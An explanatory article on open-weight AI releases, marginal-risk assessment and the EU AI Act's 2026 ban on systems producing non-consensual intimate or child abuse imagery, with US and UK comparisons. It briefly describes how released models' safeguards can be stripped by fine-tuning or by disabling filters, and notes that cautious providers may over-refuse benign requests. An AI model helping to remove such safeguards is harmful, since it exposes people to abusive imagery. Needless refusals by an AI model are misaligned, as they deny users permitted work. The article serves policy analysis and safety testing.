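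The makers of the first BlenderBot said they released it to help others fix the remaining safety problems, and ParlAI's *BlenderBot 2.0* page gives the same reason for release. Open weights also let a hospital or a small company use a model without sending private data to a supplier, and keep it available after its developer loses interest.

The main argument on the other side is that the developer cannot take the weights back. An operator can switch off a hosted model the same day it turns out to be dangerous, but every downloaded copy of a model would still have the same danger, and publishing the discovery may help people exploit it.

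BlenderBot 3 gives some support to each side. Its makers learned most about hostile users from the website, which they could have run without publishing any weights. But they also published the conversations, and outsiders who have the weights can test the makers' conclusions. Outsiders who have access only to a hosted service can measure its outputs but often can't tell whether the model or a filter was responsible for them.

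Releasing weights on request is a compromise. It allows some independent checking, but the developer chooses who does it, and may turn down its harshest critics or good researchers without a well-known employer.

The debate over open weights continued in July 2025. The US government's AI Action Plan encouraged them, partly because they let businesses use AI without depending on one supplier. That same month, Mark Zuckerberg, whose company had published many models, wrote that Meta would have to be careful about what it open sourced as AI became more powerful.

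### How much risk does a release add?

The marginal risk of a release is the harm it adds to what people could already do. This risk can be small even when the model is dangerous. For example, if ten free chatbots already insult people on request, releasing another changes little. Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues argued in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024) that decisions about open weights should depend on marginal risk.

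Kapoor and colleagues propose six steps for assessing the risk that an open model adds. An analyst first describes a specific threat, including who would cause the harm and how. The analyst then estimates how large the risk already is without the open model, and how well existing defences work. Next, the analyst gathers evidence of the risk the model adds and assesses how easily people could defend against it. Finally, the analyst states the uncertainties and assumptions. Most of the earlier misuse studies that Kapoor and colleagues examined had left out some of these steps.

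The answer depends on the threat. For insults, publishing Multi-Modal BlenderBot's tuned weights would have added little even in 2021, because the text-only BlenderBot was already public and bullies can write their own insults. An open image editor that makes convincing fake nudes gives people something they could not easily get before, at least if it is the first of its kind, because few people can make such fakes by hand and a mainstream service with working safeguards will refuse.

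Judging a release only by the risk it adds to existing tools has a weakness. Suppose each new open model raises some risk by 5% compared with the one before. Each release looks harmless by comparison, but after 20 releases the risk is 1.05²⁰, or about 2.7, times what it was. A developer can also cite a rival's reckless release to argue that its own adds no risk. One remedy is to compare each model with the tools available at a fixed date as well as with the latest ones.

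Another objection is that nobody can observe marginal risk before a release. The developer has to forecast how much harm strangers will do with the model, and can't undo the release if the forecast is too low. Critics therefore want the developer to prove that the added risk is small, while supporters think vague fears don't justify withholding something useful. The supporters seem right about rude chatbots, since the worst outcome is limited and the benefits to research are real, but when a model could help with weapons, even a small chance of a large mistake may be too much.

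A risk comparison should consider ease of use as well as capabilities. If a service refuses 90% of abusive requests and suspends people who persist, a model that fulfills such requests privately and without limits adds risk even if its output is no better.

OpenAI tried to measure the added risk in 2025, before it published the weights of gpt-oss, a text-only model. Its researchers fine-tuned the model to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking, as a malicious deployer might. The fine-tuned model was weaker than o3, OpenAI's hosted model, and at most slightly more capable in biology than other open models. These results contributed to the decision to publish.

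This is a much better test than trying the model only with its safety training intact. But OpenAI designed the test and also wanted to release the model, and its researchers may have missed methods that outsiders will discover later. A test for an image-capable model would also need to cover harms such as sexual deepfakes, where one convincing picture is enough to do harm.

### How developers release image-capable models now

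Developers still release models both as hosted services and as open weights. OpenAI's system card for ChatGPT Images 2.5 and Google Cloud's documentation for Gemini's image generation describe hosted services with several layers of safeguards. Outsiders can't remove these safeguards, and each company can change them for all its users at once.

Alibaba, by contrast, publishes the weights of its Qwen3-VL chat models, which accept images. This lets researchers such as He and colleagues add any guard model, but it also lets deployers run the models without one.

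Some developers also publish safety classifiers. Anyone can download Meta's Llama Guard models, and newer versions can process images. These classifiers save well-meaning deployers the work of building a filter, as ParlAI's safety layer did for BlenderBot. Deployers still have to choose a classifier that suits their users, pay for the extra computing and check that it works on the kinds of pictures those users send.

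## What does the law require before release?

Some releases are illegal in any form. Since 2 December 2026, EU law has banned AI systems that make child sexual abuse material or intimate images of real people without their consent. The ban can apply even to a general image editor whose developer intended neither use. Developers do not need approval before a release, so they have to judge for themselves whether a system is lawful, and the authorities may later disagree.

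The ban is part of the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence. According to *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, a summary by the law firm Cuatrecasas, the European Commission's November 2025 proposal to change the Act did not include the ban. The Council, which represents the member governments, and the European Parliament each added a version in March 2026, two months after the Grok scandal. The final text is in *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*.

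Before the ban, no EU law specifically prohibited such tools. Euronews (2026) describes a mix of rules on data protection, image rights, privacy and platform liability.

### What the ban covers

The regulation adds two points to Article 5(1) of the AI Act. Point (ba) covers realistic images, video, audio or similar material that shows an identifiable person's intimate parts, or shows the person in sexually explicit activity, without their explicit consent. Point (bb) covers child sexual abuse material, including wholly artificial images, regardless of consent.

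Point (ba) is narrower than it may look. Recital 12, one of the regulation's introductory paragraphs that help courts interpret the articles, excludes cartoons, pictures of people who don't exist, and partly nude pictures that reveal no intimate parts. Many of the pictures Grok made in January showed people in underwear or swimwear, so point (ba) would probably not cover them, however degrading they were. Article 5(1b) also exempts edits to an existing intimate picture that don't make it more revealing or explicit, such as brightening it.

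Critics wanted a broader ban. *EU Lawmakers Move to Ban AI Nudifiers, but Enforcement Remains Unclear* (Soares, 2026) quotes Silvia Semenzin, a researcher on digital violence, who gives the example of AI-generated pictures of Muslim women without their hijabs. A woman may experience such a picture as a serious violation, but it shows nothing the regulation counts as intimate. Semenzin also wants to require whoever makes or shares an image to prove consent, so that victims don't have to prove they never gave it.

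### When a provider breaks the ban

The AI Act calls a company that offers an AI system under its own name a "provider". This usually includes someone who builds a public website or app on another developer's model, although AI researchers would often call that person a deployer.

Under Article 5(1a), a provider breaks the ban by offering a system whose intended purpose is to make the banned material. An app that advertises undressing strangers clearly fits this description. An app for making nude pictures of consenting adults could be lawful, but under recital 12 its provider should have a reliable way to collect and demonstrate their consent.

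A system with an innocent purpose breaks the ban only if all of these conditions hold:

- The banned output is reasonably foreseeable, given the system's design, training, architecture, capabilities or features for users.
- The output is reproducible.
- Nobody has to make a significant technical modification to get it.
- The system lacks "reasonable and adequate" safeguards to reliably prevent the output and to correct misuse that somebody observes or reports.

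The last condition requires both prevention and correction, so a provider that has a good filter but ignores reports of misuse could still break the law.

The regulation doesn't define "reproducible". A request that produces a banned image nearly every time must count. It is less clear whether a failure that happens once in 10,000 tries counts, although at that rate a service that makes a million images a day would produce about 100 banned ones.

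Recital 12 gives examples of suitable safeguards:

- data cleaning, which removes harmful material from the training data
- refusal training
- safe prompt design and output controls
- runtime prompt guardrails, which check requests as they arrive
- content classification and filtering
- usage restrictions
- abuse detection
- notice and action mechanisms, through which people can report an image and the provider responds

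A provider doesn't have to use all of these measures, but those it chooses must be reasonable for the particular system, match the state of the art, and demonstrably prevent the output or make it sufficiently unlikely. They must also allow for foreseeable attempts to get around them. The Irish law firm William Fry suggests in *AI Act Prohibitions And Marking Deadline* (2026) that a provider relying only on its terms of use would struggle to show that its safeguards are adequate.

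The word "demonstrably" gives providers a strong reason to test before release and keep the results. William Fry advises them to have a written assessment of whether banned output is foreseeable and reproducible, evidence of their safeguards and tests, and a process for acting on reports.

### How the test applies to three releases

No court has had time to apply this test, so the answers below are interpretation.

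Multi-Modal BlenderBot is almost certainly outside the ban because it produces only text, even if that text is rude. Point (ba) covers "images, videos, audio or similar material", and point (bb) takes its definition from an older directive that concerns visual material and live performances. If someone connected the model to an image generator, however, the combined system would have to pass the test.

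Other parts of the AI Act would also require little of Multi-Modal BlenderBot if its makers released it today. Developers of the most powerful general-purpose models must run and document adversarial tests, but this model is far too small for that rule to apply. Providers must also mark AI-generated content, including text, in a machine-readable form. According to William Fry, the Act makes no exception for short texts, but a voluntary code of practice doesn't require watermarks on those under 200 tokens, or roughly 150 words. Nearly all of the model's replies would be shorter than that. So EU law does little about the insults that worried the makers, and the ban doesn't cover bad advice.

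A hosted image editor without filters is much more likely to be illegal. A company might run a website where users upload a photo and describe the change they want. It advertises the site for holiday pictures, but the model will undress anyone on request. After the Grok case, this misuse is foreseeable. The same plain request works repeatedly, and users don't have to modify anything. If the model itself reliably refused such requests, the website might be lawful without a separate filter, because the regulation doesn't prescribe any particular safeguard. But seven of the nine image-editing models that Bouchaud and Semenzin tested complied, so a company that put one of those seven online without adding safeguards would probably break the ban.

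The hardest case is an open-weight model that produces banned output only after somebody alters it. The AI Act's general exemption for open-source systems does not cover banned practices. But suppose a developer removes nude pictures from the training data, trains the model to refuse abusive requests and publishes the weights. A stranger then fine-tunes the model on thousands of nude photographs and opens an undressing website. The developer has probably done nothing illegal, because the banned output required a significant technical modification. The stranger is the provider of a new system with a banned purpose.

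Podgoršek and Vieth-Ditlmann (2026) recommended something close to this in *Addition to the AI Act*, written for the human rights organisation AlgorithmWatch while lawmakers were still negotiating. They argued that liability should rest with whoever removes the safeguards and misuses the model. They feared that the ban could otherwise harm open-source developers who had taken reasonable care.

The answer is less clear when the alteration is easy. If the only safeguard is a filter that a user can disable by deleting one line of code, the release may well break the ban. Many image generators also accept small add-on files that change what they produce. Training such a file takes real work, but anyone can then load it in minutes, and the regulation doesn't specify whether the effort of training or of loading matters.

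It is also uncertain whether weights on their own count as an AI system. The AI Act treats a model as a component that becomes a system when someone adds other parts, such as a user interface. On a strict reading, the ban would not cover publishing bare weights, and only people who build apps with them would be responsible. However, recital 12 mentions open-source releases in its discussion of how providers should correct misuse, so lawmakers evidently expected the ban to cover at least some such releases.

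Since a developer can't recall downloaded copies, recital 12 requires only corrective measures that are reasonable given how the provider released the system. Fixing the next version and warning users might be enough.

### Is "reasonable and adequate" too vague?

The regulation sets no maximum failure rate, so a provider can't tell from it whether a low rate is acceptable. Article 5(1a) requires safeguards that "reliably prevent" banned output, while recital 12 allows measures that "sufficiently reduce" its likelihood, which seems more lenient. In OpenAI's tests of ChatGPT Images 2.5, 0.52% of sexual prompts still produced an unsafe image that the filters missed. Those images did not necessarily show real people, but if a system made banned images at that rate, someone trying such prompts at random would need about 575 tries for a 95% chance of getting one.

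A developer can therefore work hard on safeguards and still not know whether a release is lawful. Cautious companies may respond by refusing too many requests. A charity that wants an illustration for a leaflet on breast examination might find that no mainstream image generator will make one, even though the ban doesn't cover pictures of people who don't exist.

But there are good reasons for a flexible standard. A numerical limit on the failure rate would mean little without an official set of tests, and companies would soon train their systems to pass those. Because recital 12 refers to the state of the art, the standard should also rise as safeguards improve. A ban on every system that could produce such an image would be clearer but much too broad, because, as Podgoršek and Vieth-Ditlmann point out, no provider can be certain that users won't get around its safeguards.

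Developers most need worked examples of systems that pass and fail. The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026) reports that the Commission published draft guidelines on 2 December and is accepting comments until 8 January 2027. Providers therefore had no final guidance when the ban began. The new guidelines will supplement the February 2025 guidelines on the AI Act's other banned practices.

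### What users may not do

Under the AI Act, a "deployer" is anyone who uses an AI system for purposes that aren't purely personal. Deployers break the ban only if they use a system in order to make the banned material. An estate agent may use an unfiltered image editor to brighten kitchen photos, even if its supplier is breaking the law by offering it.

The AI Act doesn't cover many abusers because it exempts personal use. If a teenager at home uses an AI tool to make a fake nude from a classmate's photo, the Act doesn't apply to him, and his conduct is a matter for national criminal law. The tool's provider can still be liable.

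### How large are the fines?

The maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover. The higher figure applies to most companies and the lower one to small and medium-sized enterprises (Jarovsky, 2026, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*). "Small mid-caps", the next size up, get no reduction for this ban. The turnovers in the table are invented.

| Company | Annual turnover | 7% of turnover | Maximum fine |
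|---|---|---|---|
| Tiny app maker | €100,000 | €7,000 | €7,000 |
| Small company | €10 million | €700,000 | €700,000 |
| Small mid-cap | €100 million | €7 million | €35 million |
| Large company | €10 billion | €700 million | €700 million |

The possible fine is serious for a large company and could ruin a small mid-cap. But a €7,000 fine may not deter a tiny business whose whole income comes from digitally undressing people. The more important penalties for such a business are losing access to the EU market and prosecution under criminal law, which still applies alongside the ban.

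### Who will enforce the ban?

National authorities and the Commission's AI Office share supervision. With some exceptions, the AI Office alone supervises systems built on a general-purpose model when the same company or group made both. It also supervises systems that are part of a very large online platform or search engine. Grok on X would probably be its responsibility on both grounds. A national authority would normally supervise an independent app built on somebody else's open weights.

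In June 2026, according to Soares, only eight of the 27 member states had designated a national authority to enforce the AI Act, and even those authorities had limited powers until their parliaments passed national laws. Sadia Berdaï of Luxembourg's data protection authority told her that it could not yet enforce the Act at all. Some countries have since caught up. William Fry describes an Irish law of 2026 that creates a central AI office and gives supervisory duties to 15 authorities.

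Enforcement may also be too slow. When national authorities ask the AI Office to act on a system under its supervision, recital 34 gives it up to four months to tell them whether it will. By comparison, Grok made more than four million images in nine days. Victims don't have to wait for a regulator, because individuals and organizations can also go directly to court.

The ban applies to foreign companies that offer their systems in the EU, but an authority in Dublin or Rome can't easily collect a fine from an anonymous operator elsewhere. Entrevue's *Sexual Deepfakes* (2026) names platforms hosted outside the EU as a particular difficulty. The network of apps linked to KeLing in Hong Kong, for example, could be hard to reach.

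Authorities can instead put pressure on the companies that bring users to such apps. On the day the ban took effect, the Commission asked Google Play, Apple's App Store, Google Search and Meta what they were doing to stop the spread of undressing apps. These were requests for information under the Digital Services Act, not findings that the companies had broken the law.

The ban will probably do most to change the behaviour of established companies that have been careless. Markéta Gregorová, a member of the European Parliament who worked on it, told Soares that most AI providers already have safeguards and would face minimal costs. Philipp Hacker, a law professor quoted by Entrevue, expects the ban to make abuse more difficult and force large companies to think harder about prevention.

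### How American and British law differ

US federal law mostly deals with images after someone has made them. The Take It Down Act of 2025 makes it a crime to publish intimate images, including AI-generated ones, of identifiable people without their consent. Since May 2026, platforms have had to remove such an image within 48 hours of a valid request from the person shown. The Act doesn't require the maker of an image editor to add safeguards, although some states have laws that go further.

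In Britain, the Online Safety Act requires platforms to deal with illegal images, but it doesn't fully cover chatbots. Since February 2026, it has been a crime to create an intimate image of an adult without consent, or to ask someone else to create one. The Crime and Policing Bill, as it stood in early 2026, would criminalise making or supplying AI tools designed to produce child sexual abuse material. The government had promised a similar ban on tools that digitally undress people.

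Suppose a man uses an unfiltered image editor to turn a colleague's photo into a fake nude and posts the result. Under the US Act, he commits a crime when he posts it, and the platform must take it down after the colleague complains. In Britain, he commits a crime when he makes the image. In the EU, the company behind the editor was probably breaking the law before he uploaded the photo.

EU politicians emphasize this difference. TechCentral.ie's *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect* quotes Michael McNamara, who helped lead the European Parliament's work on the ban. He said victims had been left to seek a remedy after discovering an image, and that the EU was now "stopping it at source". This is an advantage because a woman can't ask a platform to remove a picture she doesn't know about.

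A duty to remove images is still necessary because it applies no matter how someone made them. A ban on new tools can't erase the copies of old image generators that people already have on their computers.

### May testers look for these failures?

Testing whether safeguards work requires trying to make a system produce banned output. For pictures of adults, testers can do this lawfully by using photos of consenting volunteers or, as Bouchaud and Semenzin did, AI-generated pictures of people who don't exist.

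Testers can't use the same solution for child sexual abuse material, because artificial images are illegal too. Point (bb) makes an exception where national law provides a "without right" defence, which protects people with a legitimate reason for handling such material. Recital 13 explicitly includes adversarial testing to check whether a system complies with the ban. But the defence has to come from national law, so a tester may be protected in some member states and not in others. An independent researcher would be wise to get legal advice and the authorities' agreement before starting.

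The British government proposed a more definite solution in November 2025. It planned to let approved testers, such as AI companies and child-protection organizations, check models for this danger without committing a crime.

In 2025, US federal law had no specific exemption for testing whether a model will make sexual images of children. Developers without an exemption can test separately whether a model will make sexual images of adults and whether it will make ordinary images of children. A model that will do both may also be able to combine them, but these tests can't measure how often the model or its filters would stop a request for sexual images of children.
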